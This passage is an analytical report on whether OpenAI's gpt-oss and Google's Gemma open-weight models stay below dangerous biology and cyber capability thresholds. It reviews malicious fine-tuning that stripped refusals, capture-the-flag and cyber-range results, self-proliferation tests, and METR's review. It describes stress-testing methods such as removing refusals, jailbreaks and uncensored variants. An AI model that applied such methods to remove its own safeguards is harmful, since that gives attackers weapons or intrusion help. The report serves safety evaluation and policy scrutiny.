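# Have gpt-oss and Gemma stayed below dangerous capability thresholds since release?

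## Open weights, danger thresholds and the claims made at release

gpt-oss and Gemma are two families of large language models, the kind of AI system that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the gpt-oss models in August 2025. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has brought out several generations of Gemma, including Gemma 4 in April 2026. Both companies publish these models as open weights, which means that anyone can download the trained model, run it and alter it, and that the company cannot take it back.

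Both companies also have written policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company says a model needs extra safeguards. Such abilities include helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it stated that the larger of the two models stayed below its threshold, called High, even after OpenAI had trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. Google has published less about Gemma. Outsiders have been able to test and use the models since release, and their findings and uses provide a check on those judgements that neither company controls.

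### Why nobody can recall open weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. When a company keeps the weights on its own servers, users can reach the model only through the company. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the policy for its most capable models, lists some of the measures this allows: monitoring use, moderating accounts, verifying who users are, and patching jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse).

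None of this applies to a copy on somebody else's computer. The copy keeps its safety training, but a user can undo that by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples the user chooses. OpenAI gave this as its reason for treating open models as a different kind of risk. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety document released with the models, says that determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass refusals or optimise them directly for harm, and that OpenAI could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. Such attackers also don't have to pay for the original training. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, but the resulting file is about 61 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

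Taking the file off a website would leave the existing copies working. By the launch of Gemma 4, developers had downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times and made more than 100,000 variants, according to the announcement, Google's *Gemma 4*. Farabet and Lacombe (2026), in *Inside the Gemmaverse*, put the downloads at one billion that August. (A download is not a person, since automated systems fetch the same file many times over.)

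Licences make little difference here. VentureBeat reports that earlier Gemma models came with custom terms that restricted harmful uses and that Google could update at will. Gemma 4 and gpt-oss both use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute them. The old terms may have given Google grounds for a legal complaint, but they never gave it a way to shut the models off.

### The models

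OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August 2025. Both handle only text, and both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small share of the parameters is used to produce each fragment of text, so a large model can run on fairly modest hardware. The larger model needs a single data-centre graphics processor, and the smaller runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have.

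Gemma 4 came out in four sizes on 2 April 2026, the date of The Next Web's launch report (2026). Lacombe and Martins (2026) announced a fifth size on 3 June in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*. The Gemma figures below are from the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The second memory figure in each row is for a compressed copy of the model that stores each number less precisely.

| Model | Released | Parameters (billions) | Active at a time (billions) | Memory |
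|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 116.8 | 5.1 | one 80 GB processor |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | 20.9 | 3.6 | 16 GB |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 April 2026 | 31 | all | 64 GB, or 19.2 GB |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 2 April 2026 | 26 | 3.8 | 52 GB, or 16.2 GB |
| Gemma 4 12B | 3 June 2026 | 12 | all | 24 GB, or 7.7 GB |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2 April 2026 | 8 | 4.5 | 9 GB, or 2.3 GB |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2 April 2026 | 5 | 2.3 | 4.6 GB, or 0.8 GB |

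Google intends the two smallest Gemma 4 models for phones. After the June release, it replaced the weights of every size without changing the name, mainly to fix faults in how the models call other software, according to The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs*. A test result for "Gemma 4" can therefore refer to either of two slightly different versions. The newest entries in OpenAI's *Research* index in autumn 2026 are products it hosts itself, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, and none is an open-weight model.

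Gemma 4 31B is smaller than gpt-oss-120b but scores about as well on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives it 84.3%, and OpenAI reports 80.1% for gpt-oss-120b. The four-point gap means little because each company ran its own test. The same Google report gives 42.4% for the largest Gemma 3 model, from March 2025. GPQA measures general scientific knowledge and reasoning and has no direct bearing on weapons, but the gap between the two Gemma generations is large enough that a reassuring result for Gemma 3 is poor evidence about Gemma 4.

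### What the thresholds are

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capability, cyber capability, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. The threshold that matters for gpt-oss is High capability. In biology, this roughly means that the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

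In the model card, OpenAI describes the cyber domain as the use of a model to disrupt the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems, but does not say where in that domain High begins. It relies on what it calls indicative thresholds, which are scores on particular tests. On one set of questions about failed laboratory procedures, for example, the score to exceed is the 80th percentile among a group of biologists with doctorates. A finding of "below High" is therefore an inference from test scores to real-world ability, and that inference can be wrong even if every score is accurate.

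Google's equivalent is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), which it defines as a level at which a model, absent mitigations, may pose heightened risk of severe harm. The CCLs for cyber and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons both depend on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it. A model reaches the CBRN level if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift, in scenarios Google has worked out beforehand, to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The cyber level requires "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale".

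Both thresholds are taken from version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, two weeks after Gemma 4 came out. Version 3.0, which was in force at the release, has the same general definition of a CCL, and Google's list of changes between the two versions includes no rewording of the CBRN or cyber thresholds. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a family of closed models, used an earlier wording of the CBRN threshold, which concerned "a low-resourced actor" and a mass-casualty event.

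OpenAI and Google define their thresholds differently, so a model could cross one company's threshold and stay under the other's. In biology, OpenAI's threshold is based on whether a model helps novices with known threats, while Google's is based on the attacker's resources and the scale of the expected harm.

Google's policy applies to "frontier" models, which it defines as those whose general capabilities come near or exceed those of its other models, and it is not obvious that a Gemma model qualifies. For models behind the frontier, Google says only that it may run a preliminary check to see whether they need the full assessment. A model that reaches a CCL can still be released openly. Google recommends a level of security for such a model's weights, but allows itself to depart from it if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

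### What OpenAI claimed, and what Google claimed

OpenAI made three separate claims about gpt-oss-120b, and the evidence for or against one of them often leaves the others alone.

The default-model claim is that gpt-oss-120b, as released, stays below the indicative thresholds for High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The claim applies to the model with its refusals intact.

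The fine-tuning claim is much stronger. OpenAI simulated an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a large computing budget by training its own copies of the model to be as capable as possible, a procedure known as malicious fine-tuning. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even these copies did not reach High in either biology and chemistry or cyber. The claim doesn't cover self-improvement, because OpenAI fine-tuned only for categories in which it thought the model could plausibly reach High. This claim matters most for an open-weight model because anyone can try to remove the default model's limits.

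OpenAI asked whether releasing gpt-oss would "significantly advance the frontier of biological capabilities in open foundation models" and answered no, because on most of its tests at least one existing open model, with no special training, came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b. Later in the same document, OpenAI says only that it believes the release is "unlikely" to significantly advance the state of the art. It made no matching claim about cyber capabilities.

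All three concern the 120b model. OpenAI did not report separate fine-tuning results for gpt-oss-20b, presumably because it expected a smaller model of the same design to be no more dangerous. That expectation is reasonable, though far more people can run the smaller model at home.

Google's claims for Gemma are less explicit. In the launch announcement, Google promised the same "infrastructure security protocols" as for its proprietary models but named no capability threshold. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* adds that Gemma 4 undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini, Google's closed family. For the previous generation, the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) judged the models' CBRN knowledge to be low, but this finding is about knowledge, not a CCL.

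### Capability and refusals, absolute and marginal risk

A model that refuses a request may still be capable of carrying it out, so claims about refusals are separate from claims about capability. OpenAI also tested refusals and found the gpt-oss models about as resistant to known jailbreaks as o4-mini, one of its closed models at the time, but its fine-tuning claim is about capability and does not depend on that result.

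The most visible failures are in refusal training, as when somebody publishes a jailbreak or an uncensored version (a modified copy that no longer refuses harmful requests). Such a failure doesn't establish that the developer was wrong about the danger. Whether the model's answers would help a novice make a pathogen is a separate question, and a model that refuses nothing can still be below High. Refusals can also distort capability tests, because a model that declines the questions will score badly even if it could answer them. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning therefore included a stage that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests.

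Risk can be absolute or marginal. Absolute risk is all the risk that a model carries, while marginal risk is what its release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. A dangerous model can therefore add little marginal risk if similar models are already available. OpenAI's frontier claim is about marginal risk, and its two claims about High are about absolute risk. Google uses both measures. It defines uplift for its CCLs against a baseline without generative AI, so whether a Google model reaches a threshold doesn't depend on what rival models can do. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may take into account that other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

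Marginal reasoning is sound for a single release if the comparison is fair, but it is a weaker guide to where a series of releases leads. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only a little to the previous open model, and that model then becomes the comparison for the next release. No one has to assess how dangerous all the available open models are together. OpenAI's own comparison shifted in this way. It started with a version of DeepSeek R1, but two newer Chinese open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out before the work was finished. They made the frontier claim easier to defend without changing what gpt-oss-120b could do.

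## How the models were tested before release

OpenAI's evidence for the fine-tuning claim is in a paper that accompanied the models, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe how they trained the copies and compare them with other models. They argue that earlier safety tests of open models had a basic flaw because they measured only how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

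### The attacker OpenAI imitated

Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The limit on training is sensible, because anyone who could train such a model would gain little from OpenAI's release.

Wallace and colleagues had better tools than most real attackers would have. They used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well, and ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting. They worked on a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, whereas OpenAI's model card reports on the released version. They describe the two versions as similar in capability but warn that the numbers are not exactly comparable.

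The training stage that rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests cut its refusal rate on them to nearly 0%, while its scores on general tests such as GPQA stayed about the same.

For biology, they gave the model a web browser and trained it to search while it reasoned, because OpenAI had found earlier that browsing raises scores on tests of biological risk. They also trained it on biology questions from public and internal collections. Some of that material took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have, and Wallace and colleagues therefore treat the result as closer to an upper bound on the help a novice could get. (A novice could, of course, download a copy that somebody more skilled had trained.)

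For cyber, they trained a copy on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the solver must exploit a deliberately vulnerable program to obtain a hidden string, the "flag".

### Biology results

Most of these tests are proxy evaluations, which replace a dangerous task with a harmless one, such as finding the error in an ordinary laboratory protocol. Nobody made a pathogen in any of the tests. OpenAI compared the models with human baselines, most of them from scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience.

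| Test | Task | Human baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Explain how to fix a published protocol that contains an error | 54% (consensus), 42% (median) | Below both |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is mostly unwritten | 80% (consensus), 63% (80th percentile) | Between the two |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find and fix errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |
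| Virology troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions on problems in virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above |
| Long-form questions | Write answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |

The consensus score for tacit knowledge is the score that the experts' most common answers would get. It is less clear what the 54% for ProtocolQA represents, because OpenAI calls it the experts' consensus in its model card, while Wallace and colleagues call it the accuracy of the 80th-percentile expert.

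The fine-tuned model exceeded the expert baseline on the long-form written questions once it stopped refusing them. The released model refuses these questions and scores about zero. On ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to work out why a procedure went wrong, the fine-tuned model scored below even the median expert, although Wallace and colleagues had added training data on protocols containing mistakes.

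ProtocolQA uses common published protocols, so a model may have seen some of them in training. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to avoid this problem. Scientists wrote out procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online, then introduced errors for the model to diagnose. The final set has 52 protocols. Since the fine-tuned model fell short here too, it probably is weak at troubleshooting, which a novice would need help with after a failed experiment. The baselines are rough because they come from only 19 scientists for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench.

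Wallace and colleagues report that most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. An attacker could therefore get much of the effect without collecting specialist data. The researchers also tried asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer, but this didn't raise its scores.

They then compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High. The fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on tacit knowledge and below it on their other three biology tests. In the model card, o3 is also ahead on tacit knowledge. The two results come from different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the discrepancy, and a one-point gap means little.

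The fine-tuned model's lead over other open models was also small. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On the long-form questions, it was within the margin of error of Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It had a statistically significant lead over all three only on TroubleshootingBench, where the original gpt-oss also led them.

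Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, so the comparison understates what an attacker could get from those models. Testing them all the same way would have narrowed the lead of gpt-oss further, which supports OpenAI's claim about marginal risk but not its claim about the High threshold.

Before release, SecureBio, an outside non-profit focused on biotechnology risks, worked with OpenAI to compare the fine-tuned gpt-oss with other models. The comparison used four sets of questions, covering dangerous pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

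OpenAI's model card gives a slightly more reassuring account, which also covers SecureBio's longer design tasks and manual probing. According to the card, SecureBio found the fine-tuned model generally better than R1-0528 but below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". OpenAI adds that the browsing set-up for R1-0528 introduced some uncertainty. SecureBio did not test Qwen 3 Thinking or Kimi K2, so the finding that those two models were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss comes only from OpenAI.

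### Cyber results

OpenAI tested cyber capability with capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges and with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. The CTF challenges were at high-school, collegiate and professional levels. Wallace and colleagues had trained the cyber copy on the two easier levels, so only the professional challenges were a fair test of it.

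Training on CTF challenges made little difference. The cyber copy scored slightly higher than the original model on the professional set, but the gap was within the margin of error. It scored three percentage points below o3, according to the model card. OpenAI counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds.

Wallace and colleagues offer some reasons for the small gain. The original model never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help much, as the trained model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and what it found advanced the task only 4% of the time. Most failures were general ones, such as misjudging how long commands would take, mishandling tools or abandoning promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on tasks of this general kind, and more CTF practice did not fix these failures.

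The cyber ranges were harder, although OpenAI graded four of the five scenarios as easy. In the fifth, the model had to break into an online shop by moving between several machines and exploiting a series of weaknesses. No model, including o3, solved any scenario unaided.

OpenAI's two documents differ on whether the models solved any scenarios when given hints, meaning a rough plan for reaching the goal. The model card states that no model solved any scenario "unaided or with hints". Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies that hints led to at least some successes. The difference matters because a moderately skilled person could supply a rough plan. If hints were enough, the range results show that gpt-oss could not attack on its own, but they don't rule out that it could help someone who knows what to try.

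Because every model scored zero, the results also don't measure how close each one came to succeeding. They support the inference Wallace and colleagues draw, that the models lacked some skill needed for an autonomous attack, but gpt-oss could have been one step short or many. OpenAI had no human baseline for these tests, though Wallace and colleagues expected that a security professional could solve all the ranges and most of the CTF challenges.

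An attacker can also simply try more often. To estimate how much that would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to the professional CTF results:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges solved within k attempts, p is the inferred chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how far the attempts resemble one another. The attempts are independent if α is 1, but at lower values the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each retry adds less. For example, if p were 20%, passing 75% would take seven attempts with α at 1 and 39 with α at 0.5. According to the fitted curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75%.

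Wallace and colleagues call the method naive, and the estimate is an extrapolation that depends heavily on α. They accept that a well-resourced attacker could make hundreds of attempts offline, for example when searching open-source code for vulnerabilities. That many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention. The estimate is therefore more reassuring about break-ins than about searches for new flaws, which an attacker with a private copy of gpt-oss can continue for as long as the hardware is available.

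### Does "below o3" mean "below High"?

Much of OpenAI's case relies on comparing gpt-oss with o3. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was, on the whole, no more capable than o3, and o3 was below the High threshold, so OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below it too. This argument holds only if o3 was well below the threshold, or if the tests could at least distinguish between models near it.

The margin in cyber looks adequate for August 2025. OpenAI judged its most capable released models, including o3, to be well below the High threshold, and the failures on the cyber ranges fit that judgement. An error of a few points in the CTF scores would not have changed the conclusion.

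In biology, o3 was much closer to the threshold. On 17 July 2025, less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI published the safety document for ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning method and describes o3 as close to the High threshold, noting that it had already scored above expert baselines on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, though o3 later fell below the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench as well.

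"Below o3" thus means below a model that had already beaten the experts on most of the original tests. METR's count of three also depends on the choice of experts. OpenAI reports that no model it tested reached the 80% consensus score on tacit knowledge, so the count presumably uses the lower baseline of 63%.

The assessment therefore depends mostly on protocol troubleshooting. One outside reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real-world troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI declined, saying that ProtocolQA gave a safety signal it couldn't get elsewhere and that removing it would leave a major gap. That is a fair reason to keep the test, but OpenAI was also admitting how much depended on it. Without ProtocolQA, o3 would have exceeded the baseline on all the remaining original tests.

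Some evidence still supports the conclusion. Two separate tests found the same weakness, and a novice would struggle to correct a model's mistakes. gpt-oss-120b makes many. On PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people, it gave wrong answers 49% of the time without browsing, compared with 36% for o4-mini. OpenAI also notes that gpt-oss can't process images, which limits its use in laboratory work that requires visual inspection. But the biology finding was a close call, unlike the cyber finding, and a modest improvement in troubleshooting could have changed it.

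### What the tests left out

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated the model. Their training data was fairly small and covered the relevant skills unevenly. The cyber data, for instance, had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no examples of real zero-days, which are flaws a program's maker doesn't yet know about.

They also gave the model simple tools, a browser or a command line, although other researchers had already improved results by having one agent plan and assign subtasks to others. Wallace and colleagues tried some alternatives on the cyber tests, including one in which the model proposed several next steps and picked the best, but none added more than four percentage points. These experiments make it less likely that the tests missed an easy improvement, but they did not include the more elaborate systems or specialised security software.

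OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. An attacker could train the model further on what OpenAI removed, but the effect of this is harder to assess because Wallace and colleagues did not try it. They have some indirect evidence that it would achieve little. They removed the refusals from o4-mini, which had not had its biology data cut in the same way, and found that it did about as well on biology as gpt-oss. This may mean that the filtering removed little of importance. But the two models may differ in other ways that offset the effect, and Wallace and colleagues still list restored data as a possible source of gains.

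All these omissions bias the results downward, because better elicitation (drawing out the most a model can do) can only raise the estimate of the model's abilities. OpenAI accordingly describes its CTF results as likely lower bounds. The results also had random error, with margins of several percentage points on some tests, which could have moved the comparisons either way.

The fine-tuning did not include gpt-oss-20b or target AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it is roughly as useful to each OpenAI researcher as a good mid-career research engineer. Wallace and colleagues considered gpt-oss far from that level and doubted that a little more training would change this, because its original training already included many software and research tasks. OpenAI also ran ordinary tests of software engineering and research replication. o3 and o4-mini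 scored highest, but gpt-oss was only two points behind o4-mini on a test in which models reproduce code changes made by OpenAI staff.

### METR's review

Before release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on its fine-tuning method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had a one-hour question session with OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI says they made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

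METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as highly urgent. In response, OpenAI fixed an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance, and reran all the models. OpenAI also added the training data on faulty protocols after METR asked for material closer to ProtocolQA. METR says the model card indicates that OpenAI adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations, but METR's own table lists 8 as adopted. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out 5 of the 6 highly urgent ones and part of the sixth.

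OpenAI kept the review narrow, accepting only recommendations that related to catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's capabilities as a whole or whether OpenAI should release it. The early results and transcripts METR received came from a fine-tuned o4-mini. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after hearing from the reviewers, and METR then read the published paper. METR therefore checked the method but did not repeat the experiments.

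METR also points out that a biology start-up with a larger budget might retrain the model for legitimate work and publish the new weights. A malicious actor could then build on those weights without needing a large budget. OpenAI's test doesn't cover this case, because it covers only an attacker who retrains the model themselves within the assumed budget.

OpenAI only partly met one urgent recommendation, which was to state clear criteria for High. METR wanted to know, for example, which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that includes test results, threat models, safeguards and more. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

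Some judgement is appropriate in such a decision, because no set of test scores shows exactly how much a model would help someone make a weapon. But the secrecy weakens the claim that gpt-oss is below the threshold. Outsiders can check whether it beats experts on ProtocolQA, but not whether doing so would make it count as High. OpenAI could also change which results count without outsiders noticing. There is no evidence that it did so here. Preregistration is meant to rule out such changes, but it can't assure people who are unable to see what was registered.

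METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval, but METR says this did not change its conclusions. The only substantial edit OpenAI requested was the removal of a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, because it regards drafts as confidential. The deleted passage concerned OpenAI's response to the request for clear High criteria. METR disclosed all this, and OpenAI did not stop it from publishing its main criticism. But readers can't see what changed between the draft and the paper on the High criteria, where the evidence is thinnest.

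### What Google reported for Gemma

Google has published fewer dangerous-capability results with each recent generation of Gemma, even as the models have improved. It reported a broad set of tests for Gemma 2, released in 2024. The 27-billion-parameter model solved 34 of 76 easy CTF challenges, 1 of 13 harder ones and none of 13 from Hack The Box, a commercial training platform. Google also tested self-proliferation, meaning the ability to set up copies of a model on other machines and obtain the resources to keep them running. Gemma 2 completed none of the 10 tasks from start to finish, though it passed 22 of the 45 intermediate steps. Google judged the model's knowledge of CBRN hazards to be low, based on multiple-choice questions.

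Google cut back its testing for Gemma 3. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* explains that, as a rule of thumb, thoroughly evaluating a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones, so Google reserved in-depth assessments for models that might pose a heightened risk. It tested Gemma 3's CBRN knowledge because the model had improved at science. As before, it used multiple-choice questions and found the knowledge low, but it gave no scores. The report's safety section contains no cyber or self-proliferation results.

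A poor result on multiple-choice questions is some evidence of safety, since a model that lacks the basic facts is unlikely to be much help with a weapon. However, Google gave no expert baseline, and the questions did not test whether the model could guide someone through a failed procedure. The report also does not describe any test of a copy that Google had fine-tuned for harm.

The safety section of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives no CBRN or cyber results and does not say whether any Gemma 4 model reached one of Google's capability thresholds (CCLs). Its evaluations cover content safety, including child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment and instructions for dangerous activities. Google found "minimal policy violations" across all model sizes and large improvements over Gemma 3.

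Google ran these tests without safety filters to measure the model's "inherent capabilities and behaviors". But a count of policy violations mostly measures how often the model refuses, not what it can do.

The Gemma 4 report cites the Frontier Safety Framework only in a general sentence about balancing development speed with targeted testing while keeping to the framework's commitments. The report also states that Gemma 4 gets the same safety evaluations as Gemini, but it is unclear whether these include Gemini's tests against the CCLs or cover only content safety. Google may therefore have CCL results for Gemma 4 that it left out of the report, or it may not have run those tests on the model.

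| Published result | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN knowledge | "Low" | "Low" | None in the technical report |
| Offensive cyber tests | 35 of 102 challenges solved | None in the technical report | None in the technical report |
| Self-proliferation | 0 of 10 tasks completed | None in the technical report | None in the technical report |

It might seem possible to borrow OpenAI's findings instead. Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b have similar scores on GPQA Diamond, but other tests show differences between them. Gemma 4 31B leads on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by 19.5% to 14.9% without tools. On Codeforces, a rating for competitive programming, gpt-oss-120b is well ahead, at 2463 against 2150. (As with GPQA, each company ran its own tests.)

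Judging by these scores, Gemma 4 31B may match or exceed gpt-oss-120b in biology knowledge and be somewhat weaker at the programming that cyberattacks require. It also accepts images, so it doesn't have the limitation in visual laboratory work that OpenAI noted for gpt-oss. OpenAI's result, which was already close to the threshold in biology, therefore can't be applied to Gemma 4 without testing, though none of this shows that Gemma 4 is near a biological threshold.

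### What Gemini's results imply for Gemma

Google's rule of thumb suggests that tests of Gemini models offer better reassurance. If a Gemini model is more capable than Gemma 4 in every relevant way, and thorough tests put it below a CCL, Gemma 4 should be below that CCL too. Google has published such tests for two generations of Gemini that came before Gemma 4.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, reached none of the CCLs. *Gemini 2.5* describes the model's answers on biological, radiological and nuclear topics as sometimes precise and potentially actionable, but says the model did not consistently get a user through all the key bottleneck steps. On the types of CTF challenge Google had used for Gemma 2, the model solved 74 of 76 easy ones, 11 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. On a newer set built around the skills that real attacks require, it solved 6 of the 12 hardest. This passed Google's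 alert threshold for cyber, which Google deliberately sets below the CCL to give early warning.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) likewise found that the model had not reached any CCL. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the same 12 hard challenges, so it again crossed the cyber alert threshold. Google then tried it on 13 challenges that were more realistic, each requiring a full attack in several stages, and it completed none. In biology and chemistry, outside testers found that the model might save time for technically trained users, but it gave people with less training minimal help and sometimes hindered them.

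Gemini 3 Pro came out about five months before Gemma 4 and was one of Google's leading models, while the largest Gemma 4 can run on a single processor. Gemini 3 Pro is very likely more capable in general. The inference from Gemini to Gemma is therefore reasonable for the models as released, and it is probably the best argument that Gemma 4 is below Google's thresholds. But the Gemma 4 report does not make this argument. It names no Gemini model as the reference and gives no comparison on dangerous tasks.

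The inference from Gemini to Gemma is weaker when Gemma has been modified. Google's CBRN tests of Gemini 3 Pro used multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and attempts by experts to extract useful information. Google does not describe testing a copy of Gemini fine-tuned to be as capable as possible in biology. That omission is easier to defend for a hosted model than for Gemma, because a specialised copy of a small open model can sometimes outperform a larger general model on a narrow task. In that case, results for an unmodified Gemini would not set an upper limit on what a modified Gemma could do.

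How much this matters depends on how far below the CCLs Gemini was. Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had reached the cyber alert threshold. In CBRN, Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons at greater length, had reached the CCL, but later analysis put it below. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold, but by then Google had revised its framework to give more weight to expected real-world harm. The change may well be an improvement, but it makes it harder to tell how much of the difference between the two CBRN results comes from the models and how much from the new method.

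Google responded to the cyber alerts by testing more often and speeding up work on mitigations. It also kept cyber and CBRN mitigations in place on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. Extra testing is the only one of these measures that Google could apply to a Gemma model after release.

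## Three readings of what has happened since

By October 2026, anyone with suitable hardware had been able to run gpt-oss for fourteen months and Gemma 4 for six. Some people would take that period as support for the developers' claims, others think it is too poorly documented to test them, and others see reasons to doubt the claims or their value. Most published views are about open weights in general. A few discuss gpt-oss by name, but hardly any discuss Gemma and Google's thresholds, so many of the arguments need adapting before they apply to either family.

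### The record supports the claims

People who want to do harm have had the same access to these models as everyone else, and the developers have had no way to stop them. If gpt-oss could guide a novice through making a pathogen, or carry out a major cyberattack alone, somebody would probably have used it that way by now, but nobody has publicly traced a catastrophe to either family. Researchers can also examine and modify the weights, which they can't do with a closed model, so a mistaken claim should be easier to expose.

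Nobody prominent seems to have published this full argument about gpt-oss or Gemma. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, comes closest in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026). Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with strong cyber abilities, and commentators were warning about an open model of the same strength. Lambert replies that GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 raised similar fears about open weights, and that both waves "came and went". But he thinks cyber may be an exception, because the danger to digital infrastructure seems more tangible to him than the earlier worries about biology. He accepts that cyber abuse could become a red line for open releases.

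Some of Lambert's reassurance doesn't apply to gpt-oss or Gemma. He guesses that running a model the size of Mythos would take around 100 data-centre processors and cost about $10,000 a day, so most people who could download it couldn't afford to run it. gpt-oss-120b needs only one such processor. The cost of running it would stop very few attackers, so if it is safe, that is because its capabilities are limited.

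OpenAI, Google and Lambert's Interconnects AI have all signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from July 2026. The letter argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that openness lets more people find weaknesses and build safeguards. It calls for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", a standard under which the lack of a known catastrophe counts in favour of open release. It does not mention gpt-oss, Gemma or any capability threshold. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the push began after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that came close to the best American ones.

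In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that their gpt-oss test results had "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the version they published at a 2026 conference, they say the results led them to believe that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". This is still a forecast from pre-release tests, though it sounds like a verdict on the release. The abstract relies on the same comparisons with o3 and other open models.

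### The record is too weak to test the claims

Nobody can see most of what people do with an open model, so the absence of known harm may be weak evidence that little harm has occurred. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about open weights in general. One coauthor, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, has also written on the benefits of open models. The paper reports that gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but a download count doesn't show how people used the model.

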